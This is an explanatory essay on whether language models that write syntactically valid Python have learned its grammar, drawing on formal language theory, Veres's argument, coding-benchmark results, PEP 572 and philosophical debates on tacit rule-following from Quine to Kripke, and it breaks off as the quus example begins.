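# Does Generating a Formal Language Correctly Show That a Model Has Learned Its Grammar?

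## What a grammar, a language and a distribution are

A programming language such as Python has a grammar, a finite set of written rules that determines which texts count as programs. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, write Python although nobody programmed those rules into them. They train by predicting what comes next in text, some of which is code. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a network trained this way learns the rules or something else that usually produces the same results.

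Suppose a model writes a thousand Python programs and Python's parser accepts them all. The parser checks a program's text against the grammar before the program runs, but it doesn't check whether the program does what it was meant to do. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2021) includes a machine-written program that is legal Python but fails all its tests. Whether the parser's acceptance of all thousand programs is good evidence that the model has learned Python's grammar depends on what "learned the grammar" means, and people use the phrase for at least four different claims. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary from formal language theory, the mathematics of sets of strings.

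### Strings and rules

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is any finite sequence of those symbols. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023), a set of university lecture notes, defines a formal language as any set of such strings. This definition doesn't involve meaning or speakers, so *The prehistory of generative grammar and Chomsky’s debt to Emil Post* keeps the word "language" for what humans learn and use, and calls the mathematical object a "stringset". Python in this sense is the set of all texts that its parser accepts, so any text is either in the language or not.

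Most languages of interest are infinite, so nobody can write them out. A grammar gets round this with a finite number of rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959), described a grammar as a device that enumerates the sentences of a language. The kind that matters most here is the context-free grammar. It has ordinary symbols, which end up in the string, and auxiliary symbols, which don't. One auxiliary symbol, usually S, is the starting point. Each production rule allows a writer to replace one auxiliary symbol with some sequence of symbols, whatever stands to its left and right. Two rules are enough for an example:

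```
S → aSb
S → ab
```

Applying the first rule twice and then the second once turns S into aaabbb in three steps: S becomes aSb, then aaSbb, then aaabbb. The derivation stops there because no auxiliary symbol is left. These rules yield ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, which are the strings of one or more a's followed by the same number of b's, written a^n b^n. The record of which rule replaced which symbol forms a parse tree. The tree for aaabbb can be written as [a [a [a b] b] b]. Brackets in a Python expression nest in the same way, since other pairs can open and close between an opening bracket and its partner.

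A finite automaton is a simpler device. It has a fixed number of states, moves from one to another as it reads each symbol, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. The languages that finite automata can recognise are the regular languages. The language of some a's followed by some b's, in any numbers, is regular, but a^n b^n is not. If an automaton with ten states reads strings of one to eleven a's, two of those strings must leave it in the same state, say the strings of three and seven a's. From there it behaves identically, so if it accepts aaabbb, it also accepts seven a's followed by three b's, which is not in the language. The same argument applies to any fixed number of states, using longer strings of a's.

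Context-free languages need a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. The stack is a memory that can grow without limit, but only its top item is accessible. Regular and context-free languages are the two lowest levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. Chomsky reported in *On the Limits of Finite-State Description* that every finite-state (regular) language can be described in terms of phrase structure, but that some languages with such a description are not finite-state.

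### Adding probabilities

We can give each of the two rules a probability of one half, so that a fair coin toss decides which rule replaces each S. The string ab then has probability 1/2 and aabb has probability 1/4. In general, a^n b^n takes n − 1 uses of the first rule and one of the second, so its probability is 2^-n, and these probabilities add up to 1. A grammar whose rules have probabilities is called a probabilistic grammar. It defines a distribution over strings, whereas the grammar without probabilities defines only a set of strings.

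A language model is also a distribution over strings, and Cotterell and colleagues define it as exactly that. It differs from a grammar in how engineers build it. A GPT-type model has no S in its inputs or outputs. Given any beginning of a string, it assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, including a special "end" symbol, and the probability of a whole string is the product of these probabilities. For the coin-tossing grammar, the first symbol is a with probability 1. After any run of a's, the next symbol is a or b with probability 1/2 each. After the first b, the next symbol is b with probability 1 until there are as many b's as a's, and then "end" with probability 1. The only difficulty is stopping after the right number of b's. The string aabb therefore gets 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 1/4, as before. This calculation gives the same distribution as the grammar without using its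 rules.

(There is a technical catch. Next-symbol probabilities don't automatically add up to 1 over finite strings. Cotterell and colleagues give the case of a coin that sticks on heads if the first toss is heads, so that half the probability goes to a sequence that never ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) works out when models leak probability in this way. The coin-tossing grammar doesn't leak, because each S has an even chance of being the last.)

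A cruder model predicts each symbol from only the previous one, using counts of which symbol follows which in strings from this source. In those counts, a is followed by a half the time and by b the other half, while b is followed by b half the time and by the end of the string the other half. These frequencies are correct, but the model generates a run of a's and then a run of b's, and the length of each run is independent of the other, so the two lengths match only one time in three (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …). Such regularities between neighbouring or co-occurring symbols are called surface statistics, and a model can use them without representing the grammar.

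A longer window would help on this toy language, because long strings are rare and a wide window covers the short ones entirely. With any fixed window, though, the model can't keep count once strings are long enough. In *Three Models for the Description of Language*, Chomsky made a stronger claim about English, that statistical approximations of this family do not come closer to the output of an English grammar as the window grows.

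The support of a distribution is the set of strings to which it gives a probability above zero. Two distributions can have the same support but give its strings very different probabilities. *PCFG vs LLM*, a research note on this report's question, uses the same two rules with a probability of 0.8 for continuing and 0.2 for stopping. The support is unchanged, but the probability of ab falls from one half to one fifth, while that of the string with ten a's and ten b's rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 37. A valid string can also have a very low probability. Under the fair coin, twenty a's followed by twenty b's has a probability of about one in a million, and an inaccurate model could easily give more than that to the invalid string aab, so no probability cut-off separates valid strings from invalid ones. With Python, the probabilities depend on what people choose to write. As the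 same note points out, some programs are more likely than others to appear on the code-hosting site GitHub, and Python's grammar contains no information about that.

### Same strings, different structures

Linguists ask more of a grammar than the right set of strings. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* gives the standard terms, which go back to Chomsky. Weak generative capacity is the capacity to yield all and only the allowable strings; strong generative capacity is the capacity to yield their structures, such as parse trees. Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they have the same strings, and strongly equivalent if they also assign the same structures. Here are two grammars for subtraction, where N stands for any digit:

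```
Grammar 1:   E → E - N     E → N
Grammar 2:   E → N - E     E → N
```

Both grammars generate 7, 7-3, 7-3-2 and every other string of digits with minus signs between them, so they are weakly equivalent. But the first groups 7-3-2 as (7-3)-2, which is 2, as in Python, and the second groups it as 7-(3-2), which is 6. If each E rule has probability one half and digits are chosen the same way in both grammars, the two distributions are also identical. Even a billion sampled strings would then not help decide which grammar the writer had used. That would take other evidence, such as the value the writer assigns to 7-3-2.

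A grammar can give one string two trees. Veres uses a textbook example, "if E1 then if E2 then S1 else S2", where the "else" can belong to either "if". When E1 is false, S2 runs only if the "else" belongs to the first "if". Such ambiguity is common in natural languages, but programmers need each program to have only one meaning. Veres notes that the official specification of Python 3.9 mixes the older notation for context-free rules with a newer formalism that removes ambiguity by trying the alternatives in a fixed order.

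### The two senses of "production"

In formal language theory a production is a rewrite rule, S → aSb for instance. Veres uses the word that way when he describes the notation for programming languages. Elsewhere in the same paper it means something a person or a model turns out, as when he credits language models with "syntactically well formed productions". Both uses are standard in their own fields. (Chomsky had a similar problem with "generate": a footnote to his 1959 paper complains that the technical use of the word had misled readers.)

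The sentence "the model has only learned the distribution of productions" is ambiguous, because "productions" can mean output strings or rewrite rules. If it means output strings, the model has learned how likely each string is, and how it does so remains open. That is a real alternative to saying that the model has the rules, and Veres needs this reading for his argument that a network can mimic Python without Python's grammar. If it means rewrite rules, the model has learned how often each rule applies, which is half the time for each rule in the example above. But a learner must already have the rule S → aSb to estimate how often it applies, so on this reading the sentence presupposes the grammar it seems to deny. The terms "production rule" and "output string" avoid the ambiguity.

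### Four things that "has learned the grammar" can mean

The claim about the model with its thousand programs could be any of these:

- Set match: the model's valid strings are the language's strings, all of them and no others.
- Distribution match: the model gives each string the probability that the source gives it.
- Mechanism match: the model's internal states and steps correspond to the symbols and rules of a grammar, and they cause its output.
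- Rule use: the model can apply a stated rule to cases it has not met, including a rule it receives for the first time.

A thousand valid programs don't show even that the model's set of possible strings matches the language. A model that writes only the string ab never makes a mistake. A more realistic example is a model that handles a^n b^n perfectly up to n = 10 but can't go further. The fair-coin source goes beyond n = 10 only once in 1,024 strings on average, so a thousand samples from this model would look much like a thousand from the source.

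It is also not entirely clear which strings belong to the model's language. The usual formula for next-symbol probabilities in a neural network never gives exactly zero, so strictly every string is in the support, including gibberish. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) makes the related complaint that the theorems concern recognisers, which classify a string as in or out of the language, while experimenters commonly test something else, such as next-symbol prediction. The paper's remedy is to train the networks as yes-or-no classifiers.

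An exact distribution match entails a set match, since identical distributions have identical support, but the set matched is the set of strings the source produces. If nobody writes a certain legal construction, a model that copies the source perfectly will leave it out too. For a match that is only close, *PCFG vs LLM* proves that the total probability q the model gives to valid strings is at least e^-KL. Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the source's strings of the logarithm of the source's probability divided by the model's. It is zero when the two distributions agree. On valid strings, the model's probability is q times what it would be if the model wrote only valid strings. Taking logarithms therefore splits the divergence into −log q plus the divergence from that valid-only model. The second part can't be negative, so −log q is at most KL, which gives the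 bound.

A divergence of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at least about 99% of the model's strings are valid. The one-symbol-window model from earlier has a divergence of 2 log 2, which guarantees that at least a quarter of its strings are valid, and the true share was a third. A high share of valid strings doesn't guarantee a low divergence, because a model can generate only valid strings and still get their probabilities badly wrong, as the 0.8 and 0.2 weights show when the source is a fair coin.

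Matching a language's strings or their probabilities doesn't show which mechanism a model uses. The two subtraction grammars agree on both and still build different trees. A model can also handle a^n b^n by counting. Veres cites a recurrent network that learned the language with internal units acting as counters, going up with the a's and down with the b's. He treats it as a network that implements a symbolic system. That seems fair, but the system is a counter, and it is less clear whether a counter amounts to the rule S → aSb. The difference would show with several kinds of bracket, because two separate counters would accept the string ([)], which has as many opening as closing brackets of each kind but doesn't nest.

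Inferring the strings from the mechanism is safer than the reverse, but it has conditions. If a system runs the language's rules, makes no errors and never runs out of memory, every string it completes is valid, and it can produce every string in the language provided each rule has some chance of applying. The probabilities may still be wrong, because the same rules can be given any weights. Real systems also make errors, so a system could have the rules and still write some invalid strings. Veres recalls Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which attention and memory interfere with.

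Rule use is the most independent of the four. A parser built for one version of Python has that version's rules in its workings but can't take in a new one. Conversely, someone who has never seen a^n b^n can read the two rules above, then a third, S → c, and work out that aacbb is now allowed. They can do this without knowing how often people write such strings, and without having known the rules beforehand. A thousand programs in ordinary Python involve no new rule, so they don't test this ability.

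## The argument from Python code, and the replies to it

AI researchers have long wanted software that writes software, but for decades such software mostly worked in small languages designed for the purpose. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, explained why language models might be able to write programs in Python. A language model writes a program one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol), so programmers don't have to build Python's grammar into it. Austin and colleagues wrote that the models "learn it from data".

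They made this remark in passing, and it sounds like common sense. The reasoning is presumably that the model must have learned the grammar from data, because nobody gave it the grammar, it had nothing else to learn from, and its programs obey the grammar far more often than they would by chance.

The conclusion is doubtful. It only repeats the observation if "learned the grammar" means that most of the model's output strings are valid. If the phrase means that the model's mechanism matches the grammar, the conclusion goes well beyond the observation, because the network may have learned something else from the same data that also produces mostly valid programs. Veres reads the remark in this second sense and rejects it.

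### Few syntax errors, many wrong programs

Veres's evidence comes from 2021 models, which were far weaker than current ones. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 programming problems from coding websites and ran models' Python solutions against test cases. The best model overall, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), fully solved only 3.9% of the introductory problems and none of the competition-level ones. Yet only about 3% of its introductory solutions had syntax errors, such as unbalanced brackets or missing colons, and Veres gives about 5% for the competition problems. Nearly all of its programs were therefore legal Python that did not fully solve the problem.

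Hendrycks and colleagues got the 3% figure after fine-tuning GPT-Neo (training it further) on problems of the same kind. They also generated its programs by beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial programs (five in this case) and extends them. The 3% therefore describes strings to which the model assigns high probability, and its error rate on strings sampled from the whole distribution could be higher. GPT-3, which is about 65 times larger, had syntax errors in about 59% of its introductory solutions. It was not fine-tuned and had only two worked examples in its prompt, and some of its errors were bad formatting of code that would otherwise have run. With so many differences between the two set-ups, the gap in error rates is poor evidence about which model had learned more of the grammar.

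Austin and colleagues used easier material, a set of 974 short tasks called Mostly Basic Programming Problems, or MBPP. Their models ranged from 244 million to 137 billion parameters, and they drew 80 programs from a model for each test problem. They report that even the smallest models wrote syntactically correct code around 80% of the time. Veres puts the larger ones at over 90%. (The 80% is a rough figure. Austin and colleagues also write that type errors and "other syntax errors" made up most of the smallest model's samples. A type error, such as adding a number to a piece of text, normally gets past Python's parser, so for both statements to hold, type errors alone must account for over 30% of the samples.)

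These models were probably not just reciting programs. Austin and colleagues had not specifically included source code files in the training data, and web pages containing code supplied only about 0.7% of its tokens. They also searched the training data for lines from the reference solutions, and found more than half the lines for only 3.3% of the problems. The search doesn't rule out that the models reused common templates with new variable names, which could produce valid code without much knowledge of the grammar.

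Veres stresses that the remaining errors are mostly about meaning. In one of the experiments he cites, a model had to predict what a program would output. It got both test cases right 8.6% of the time when given only the program, and 10.2% of the time when given only an example input and its output. He concludes that the model wasn't considering what the code meant. That is a fair reading of the results, but they are weak evidence about whether the model learned the grammar, since Python's parser can't predict a program's output either.

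Veres doesn't always separate syntax from meaning correctly. He describes an older network that wrote LaTeX, a typesetting language, and opened a block with `\begin{proof}` but closed it with `\end{lemma}`. He treats this as mainly a semantic error, since the network did close the block. But it is much the same mistake as the badly nested string `([)]`. A network that only counted open blocks would make this error, so the error is some evidence about which mechanism the network used.

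### The argument step by step

Veres published the peer-reviewed version of his paper in 2022. The argument in it is an indirect proof, in which he assumes his opponents' view and derives something absurd. With one premise (step 3) that he spelled out more fully in later writing, it goes like this:

1. A written grammar defines Python's syntax.
2. Neural networks write Python with few syntax errors.
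3. They manage this by generalising from programs they have seen, without access to the rules.
4. Suppose that a network's success in some domain, without rules, is a reason to think the domain has no rules.
5. Then we have reason to think that Python has no grammar, which is absurd given step 1. So the supposition in step 4 is wrong.

(His real target is the use of step 4 on natural language.)

Step 1 is hardly in doubt, because people wrote the grammar and Python's parser enforces it. A small qualification is that many grammars generate the same strings, so a network could have a different one from the official grammar. The low error rates already supported step 2 in 2021.

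The problem with step 3 is that "without access to the rules" is ambiguous. It can mean that nobody supplied the rules during training, which is roughly true, although web-scale training data may well include manuals that print parts of the grammar. It can also mean that the trained network contains no rules. Veres needs this second claim to say that the network only mimics Python, but it doesn't follow from the first, since a learner can start without rules and work them out from examples.

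### Implementational and eliminative networks

The terms used in this disagreement come from an earlier one about how children learn the English past tense. David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small network that turned verbs into their past tenses. It handled regular verbs such as *walk* and irregular ones such as *feel*, and it could also produce past tenses for verbs outside its training set. No unit in the network stood for a word or a rule, and Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children can learn the past tense without working out any rules. Pinker and Prince disputed this at length in *On Language and Connectionism*, after first setting out how a network could relate to a theory that uses symbols and rules.

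In an implementational network, small parts carry out elementary steps, such as matching an input against memory, and the way these parts feed into each other has the same structure as the rules. A network that implemented Python's grammar would have internal states corresponding to positions such as "inside an expression" or "inside the first line of an if statement", and it would move between them as the production rules allow. The grammar would accurately describe the network, just as a program accurately describes what a computer does even though engineers can also describe the computer's circuits.

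In an eliminative network, nobody can find a principled mapping of this kind, and the grammar is at best a rough summary of the network's behaviour. Pinker and Prince add that the grammar and the network might give different outputs in special cases, so unusual strings could be a way to recognise an eliminative network. They also mention other signs, such as whether damage to the network removes one component of the symbolic theory and leaves the others working.

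Veres argues that a network of either kind gives no reason to doubt that Python has a grammar. If the network implements Python's grammar, we learn nothing new about Python from it, because we already had the grammar. If it is eliminative, it imitates a rule-governed language without using the rules, so its success is not evidence that the language lacks rules.

This defence of grammars works without settling which kind of network we have. But the dilemma leaves out an intermediate possibility, which Pinker and Prince call "revisionist-symbol-processing connectionism". Such a network has separable, meaningful parts that behave like symbols, but they differ from the ones a theorist would have written down. A network could track open brackets and indentation levels and combine them in an orderly way, while having nothing that corresponds to the official grammar's category "expression". It would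 be odd to say either that such a network had no rules or that it had simply implemented the published ones.

Veres thinks that current networks are eliminative, partly because they compute with vectors (long lists of numbers) and words with similar vectors have similar effects. He also points out that a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, so "I" has one vector in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob". He takes this to contradict the idea that a whole gets its meaning from parts with fixed meanings.

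None of this settles the question for Python. Any parser has to treat the same symbol differently in different contexts. `=` assigns a value in `x = 1` and names an argument in `f(x=1)`, so a network whose internal state for `=` never changed would be worse at Python's grammar. As for the vectors, Pinker and Prince point out that rules are hard to see in a network's units and connections, but they are also hard to see in the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems.

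Veres has a more useful argument, because it makes a prediction that experiments can check. In a symbolic system, "P and Q" implies P however complicated P is. He expects a network to fail at this inference when the formulas weren't in its training data.

### Two conclusions, one of them assumed

The Python case supports the conclusion that a network's success in a domain does not show that the domain lacks rules. Networks succeed at Python, which everybody knows has rules, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general principle. A defender of the principle could say instead that success is weak evidence against rules, but would then have to explain why it counts as evidence at all when it points to the wrong answer for Python.

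The conclusion that the network has not learned Python's grammar is a separate one. Veres assumes it rather than deriving it from the Python case: his paper says the grammar is "by hypothesis, not learned by the LM". Charitably read, he may be borrowing a premise from his opponents, who advertise their networks as working without rules, to argue against them by indirect proof. But he can't then keep that premise as a finding about networks.

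Veres also appeals to parsimony. He thinks the simplest hypothesis is that a model handles code and natural language through the same mechanism, and that this mechanism is not learning the grammar. A shared mechanism is a reasonable guess, although one network could easily contain several. But the shared mechanism could just as well be one that extracts grammars from examples in any language, so parsimony doesn't favour his view.

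### The assignment expression

Veres later added a test case that he thinks separates rule-followers from statistical learners. It is a piece of syntax that Python didn't always have. Angelico, Peters and van Rossum (2018), in *PEP 572*, proposed that programmers should be able to give a value a name in the middle of an expression, with the new operator `:=`. They dated the proposal 28 February 2018, and the operator arrived in Python 3.8. Python-checkins' *Issue 35224*, a change to the release notes for that version, has the example that Veres uses, which begins with this line:

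```
if (n := len(a)) > 10:
```

The line after it prints a warning about the list's length, with the value of `n` followed by the word "elements". When the list `a` has twelve items, Python computes its length, assigns 12 to `n`, and compares 12 with 10. The condition holds, so the program prints that the list is too long and has 12 elements. Older versions of Python needed a separate line for `n = len(a)`.

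Two lines from the official grammar cover part of this. Square brackets mark an optional part, and "suite" means the block of code that follows:

```
if_stmt               ::= "if" assignment_expression ":" suite ...
assignment_expression ::= [identifier ":="] expression
```

Veres argues that if a model's training data predates 2018, the data won't include this construction, and the model will have no way to determine that it is legal. A human programmer can check the grammar. He allows that a model might learn the construction from a few examples. But some of those might come from students who wrote `if (n = len(a)) > 10` by mistake, and without the grammar the model couldn't determine which form was correct.

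The ability is worth testing, but Veres's comparison is unfair because only the human is given the new rule. A model that had learned the grammar of Python 3.7 perfectly would correctly reject the new line, which is invalid in that version. So would a human expert in Python 3.7 who hadn't heard of the change. A model's failure to guess a future change to Python therefore doesn't show that it failed to learn the grammar of Python 3.7.

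A fair version would give both of them the new rule and then ask about strings they haven't seen. That would be a test of rule use. *PEP 572* supplies good material for it, because it lists many near-misses:

```
(y := f(x))                      valid
y := f(x)                        invalid
foo(x := 3, cat='vector')        valid
foo(cat=category := 'vector')    invalid
```

An experimenter would put the relevant rules in the prompt and ask the model whether each string is valid. Asking the same questions without the rules would show how much the model could guess from the strings' appearance. Recent training code already contains `:=`, so the experiment would now need newer or invented syntax.

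Consulting the specification is also harder for humans than Veres suggests. The optional part of the `assignment_expression` rule allows a line without parentheses, `if n := len(a) > 10:`, which is legal but means something different from the line Veres quotes. The `:=` operator binds less tightly than `>`, so `n` becomes the result of the comparison, and the program prints a message about a list with "True elements". The line Veres quotes has parentheses, which require another rule from elsewhere in the grammar.

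A check of the grammar alone would accept some programs that Python rejects. For example, Python rejects `[i := i+1 for i in range(5)]` because the loop already uses the name `i`. Angelico and colleagues explain this as a contradiction about where the name belongs. Python detects such clashes after parsing, when it analyses names. They also describe one prohibition as broader than necessary, because the analyser in the standard implementation couldn't easily distinguish the harmful cases from the harmless ones.

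Veres concedes that many programmers don't consult the grammar and instead copy the form of a few examples. If so, the fact that humans can look up the grammar does little to explain how they write Python when they don't. Their fluency might rest on rules or on habit, and the existence of a manual doesn't show which.

### What readers replied

When Veres made his case online, he claimed at one point that models' ability to reproduce Python strings shows that the models are not informative about Python's grammar. One reader thought this was backwards. The reader granted that valid output doesn't prove that a model has the grammar, but argued that a model that can write Python is surely more likely to have it than one that can't.

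Veres replied with a reworded claim, that if a model reproduces Python strings without any operations that correspond to the grammar's production rules, it isn't informative about the grammar. This is much easier to accept, but only because it is now limited to models that lack such operations, and whether a given model lacks them is what is in dispute. For a model that has them, Veres relied on the other half of his dilemma, that an implementational network is less interesting because it offers no radical new account of Python. Such a network may well be less interesting, but it would still have learned the grammar.

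Another reader pointed out that a language model that only predicts the next symbol could, in principle, also be a general grammar checker, because the sequences to which it gives probabilities can themselves contain a grammar. For example, each sequence could consist of some production rules, then a string, then "yes" or "no". The model could give "yes" a probability of 1 whenever the rules generate the string, and "no" a probability of 1 otherwise. After the rules S → aSb and S → ab, it would continue aabb with "yes" and aab with "no". If the rule S → c were added, it would continue aacbb with "yes".

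Veres agreed that language models can classify strings as grammatical, though he regarded this as a shortcut compared with the correct method of looking up the grammar. He would not object to the claim that natural language has a grammar and that networks can check strings against it. He objected to people who deny that there is a grammar at all, and the Python case does support that objection.

Such a distribution exists, but training on ordinary text might never lead a network to it. The reader accepted that the distribution looked hard to learn, and only denied that this made learning it impossible.

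### How far valid code should move the odds

The objection that valid output should count in favour of the grammar is about probabilities, so we can assess it with Bayes' rule. The two hypotheses are that a network's internal steps match a grammar and that the network relies on surface statistics. (A revisionist network is another possibility, left out here to keep the arithmetic simple.) Evidence multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

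Suppose, using made-up figures, that a network that has learned the grammar has a 0.99 probability of writing mostly valid Python. A network that has learned only surface statistics has also trained on a great deal of code, so suppose its probability is 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Seeing mostly valid Python would therefore move someone who started at even odds from 50% to about 52% in favour of the grammar.

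So the reader was right about which way the evidence points, and Veres was right that valid code proves little. But his position doesn't provide evidence that a network lacks the grammar. Valid code would lower the odds that a network has learned the grammar only if a network without it were more likely to write such code than a network with it, and Veres gives no reason to think so.

A network that relies on surface statistics should do badly on strings nested much more deeply than any in training. Let's say it would pass such a test with probability 0.20, while a network that has learned the grammar would pass with probability 0.99. A pass then multiplies the odds that the network has learned the grammar by 4.95, which raises even odds to a probability of about 83%. A failure divides the odds by 80 (0.80/0.01), which is probably too harsh. A network could have learned the grammar and still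 run out of memory on deep nesting, so 0.99 is generous for this test.

Generating more valid programs doesn't make up for weak evidence. If the hypotheses predicted fixed validity rates of 99% and 90% for each program, independently of the others, each valid program would multiply the odds by 1.1, and a hundred would multiply them by nearly 14,000. But the hypotheses don't predict this. The 0.90 is the chance that a statistics-only network turns out to be good at writing valid code, and once we know that a network is good at it, we should expect another hundred valid programs under either hypothesis.

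Most of the disagreement is therefore about the 0.90. Somebody who doubts that surface statistics are enough to get brackets and indentation right over a whole program might put it at 0.10, and then ordinary valid code raises the odds that the network has learned the grammar about tenfold. Veres, who thinks that networks mimic Python very well without its grammar, has to put it close to 1. Settling who is right would take evidence about how well systems that definitely lack the grammar can write Python, not more valid programs from the same network.

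## Following a rule and merely fitting it

Philosophers debated whether correct output shows knowledge of the rules long before neural networks wrote Python, mostly using examples about people. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, complained that Chomsky and his followers credited speakers with unconscious rules without making clear what evidence could reveal those rules.

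### Two grammars for the same sentences

Quine imagines two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books, one based on the old Latin-style grammarians and the other on the linguist Otto Jespersen. He stipulates that both sets of rules yield exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Both grammars *fit* all the pupils, because both correctly describe how they speak, but each *guides* only the half who were taught it. A rule guides people only if it helps cause their behavior, and on Quine's account this requires that they know the rule and can state it. Both grammars also fit native speakers of English, but neither guides them.

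The two grammars are weakly equivalent, like the two for subtraction. Chomsky held that native speakers have one particular grammar in mind and not its equivalents, even though they can't state it. Quine found this puzzling because it is more than fitting a rule and less than being guided by one. He accepted that people unconsciously conform to rules if this only means that the rules fit their behaviour, as the law of falling bodies fits falling bodies. But he asked what evidence could favour one grammar over an equivalent one. Judgements about which strings are well formed can't distinguish the grammars, because they agree on every string.

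Quine reduces the problem to a sentence ABC, which one grammar divides into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. He objects to asking native speakers which division is right, because nobody yet knows how to interpret the question. Asking a chatbot which rules it uses has the same problem, since reciting Python's grammar doesn't show that it uses those rules to write code. Quine is more hopeful about indirect evidence, such as which inferences people accept. Similarly, people who say that 7-3-2 equals 2 seem to be grouping 7-3 together. Their answer isn't conclusive, since they could also get 2 by adding 3 and 2 and subtracting the total from 7, but it is a different kind of evidence from a list of well-formed strings.

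Chomsky's reply, as Hornstein (1998) summarises it in *Noam Chomsky*, mainly addressed Quine's similar claims about translation. Chomsky took Quine to be saying that linguistics has a special problem, in that there is no right choice between competing theories. He answered that Quine had found only the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence. Several theories can fit the data in physics too, and physicists don't conclude that none of them is right. Chomsky also rejected the demand that speakers be conscious of their rules. If a theory correctly described every step from a sound wave reaching the ear to the listener's comprehension, he saw no reason to require that the listener also be aware of those steps.

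Chomsky seems right about consciousness, and also that hidden rules can be a matter of fact. A brain or a network has some mechanism, and either it groups 7-3 first or it doesn't. But his reply doesn't meet Quine's demand for evidence. A new measurement may decide between two physical theories that fit the data so far, but no further strings will decide between two weakly equivalent grammars, so the linguist has to name some other kind of evidence. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King argues that Chomsky never adequately answered Quine's criticisms, a view that King says goes against the general consensus.

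Peterson's *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* describes a further response from Quine's defenders. They argue that some fact makes a physical theory true or false, whether or not anyone can discover it, but that there is no such fact about meaning. Whether this also applies to a network's grammar depends on the network. If a network handles a^n b^n by counting, there may be no fact about which of two equivalent grammars it uses, because it uses neither.

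### A hundred sentences from twenty words

The philosopher Gareth Evans described evidence of the kind that Quine wanted. His example, in *Reply: Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), is about meaning rather than syntax, and it uses a language small enough to list. There are ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Each sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and b for Harry, while F means "is bald" and G means "is happy". Here are two theories of what the sentences mean:

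```
Sentence theory (100 axioms)
  Fa is true if John is bald.
  Fb is true if Harry is bald.      ... and 98 more

Word theory (21 axioms)
  a stands for John.                ... and 9 more names
  F applies to bald things.         ... and 9 more predicates
  A predicate followed by a name is true if the predicate
  applies to what the name stands for.
```

Both theories give the same result for every sentence, so a speaker who understands all 100 fits both. Evans proposed treating them as claims about what causes her understanding. If the sentence theory is true of her, she has 100 separate dispositions, each with its own cause. If the word theory is true of her, one state helps cause her understanding of every sentence containing a, and another helps cause her understanding of every sentence containing F.

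This difference should show when she learns the language. Suppose a teacher explains the ten sentences about John and the ten about baldness, which makes 19 sentences because Fa is in both groups. By comparing them, a learner can work out what each of the twenty words contributes. If she has done so, and also grasps how names and predicates combine, she will understand the other 81 sentences, such as Gb, without further teaching. A speaker with 100 separate dispositions would have to be taught each of those 81 sentences individually.

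The pattern of sentences a speaker loses is also evidence of how the speaker understood them. After a brain injury, a speaker might stop understanding the ten sentences that contain the name a, while still understanding the other 90. We would expect this if the injury had destroyed one state that all ten shared. If it had instead removed ten of 100 separate items at random, the chance that all ten would have a word in common is less than one in 800 billion. The items might not be lost at random. If a notebook had all the sentences containing a on one page, tearing out that page would remove them together. But the sentences containing F would then be on ten different pages, and losing exactly those would take damage to all ten. A notebook would therefore be a poor explanation of a speaker who could suffer either kind of loss.

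In 1987, Martin Davies added that we can also look at how speakers revise their understanding. If a speaker learns that a really stands for Jack, the word theory leads us to expect that her understanding of all ten a-sentences will change together. Davies also used revision to distinguish the word theory from a similar theory with only twenty axioms. This theory has no general axiom about combining words, so each predicate's axiom includes the instruction, for example "F followed by a name is true if what the name stands for is bald". Suppose that speakers start using these sentences to describe how things were yesterday. Someone with the general axiom needs one revision to reinterpret all 100 sentences, whereas someone without it needs ten and might make them one predicate at a time.

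Davies's criterion roughly requires the causes inside the speaker to have the same structure as the derivations in the theory. Wherever the theory uses one axiom to derive many results, the speaker must have one state that helps to produce all the corresponding performances. This gives mechanism match a fairly precise meaning. A network would meet the criterion for the rule S → aSb if the same internal component carried out every application of the rule, whether the string was three levels deep or thirty.

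The criterion wrongly groups many neural networks with lookup tables. A distributed network encodes each word across many units, and the encoding shifts with context, so the network may have no single state that it uses for all ten a-sentences. A table with 100 separate entries has no such state either. Yet the network might learn 19 sentences and get the other 81 right, which the table can't do. Davies could count a family of similar states as one, but he would then have to specify how similar they must be.

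None of this requires the speaker to believe the axioms in the ordinary sense. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, separates the view that speakers implicitly believe the axioms from the view that the axioms describe speakers' dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. He associates the second view with Evans, who contrasted a rat that avoids a food after it has made the rat ill with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat only avoids the food, but the person can also use the belief to warn a friend or poison an enemy. Tacit knowledge of a grammar is more like the rat's disposition. Likewise, a network could have a mechanism that matches Python's grammar without being able to answer questions about that grammar.

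### Plus and quus

Evans assumes that we can say which rule a speaker's dispositions manifest. Saul Kripke attacked this assumption in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), with an argument he drew from reading Ludwig Wittgenstein. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives Kripke's main example. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" you have always meant a different function, *quus*, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, and so you should have answered 5. All your previous answers fit both functions.

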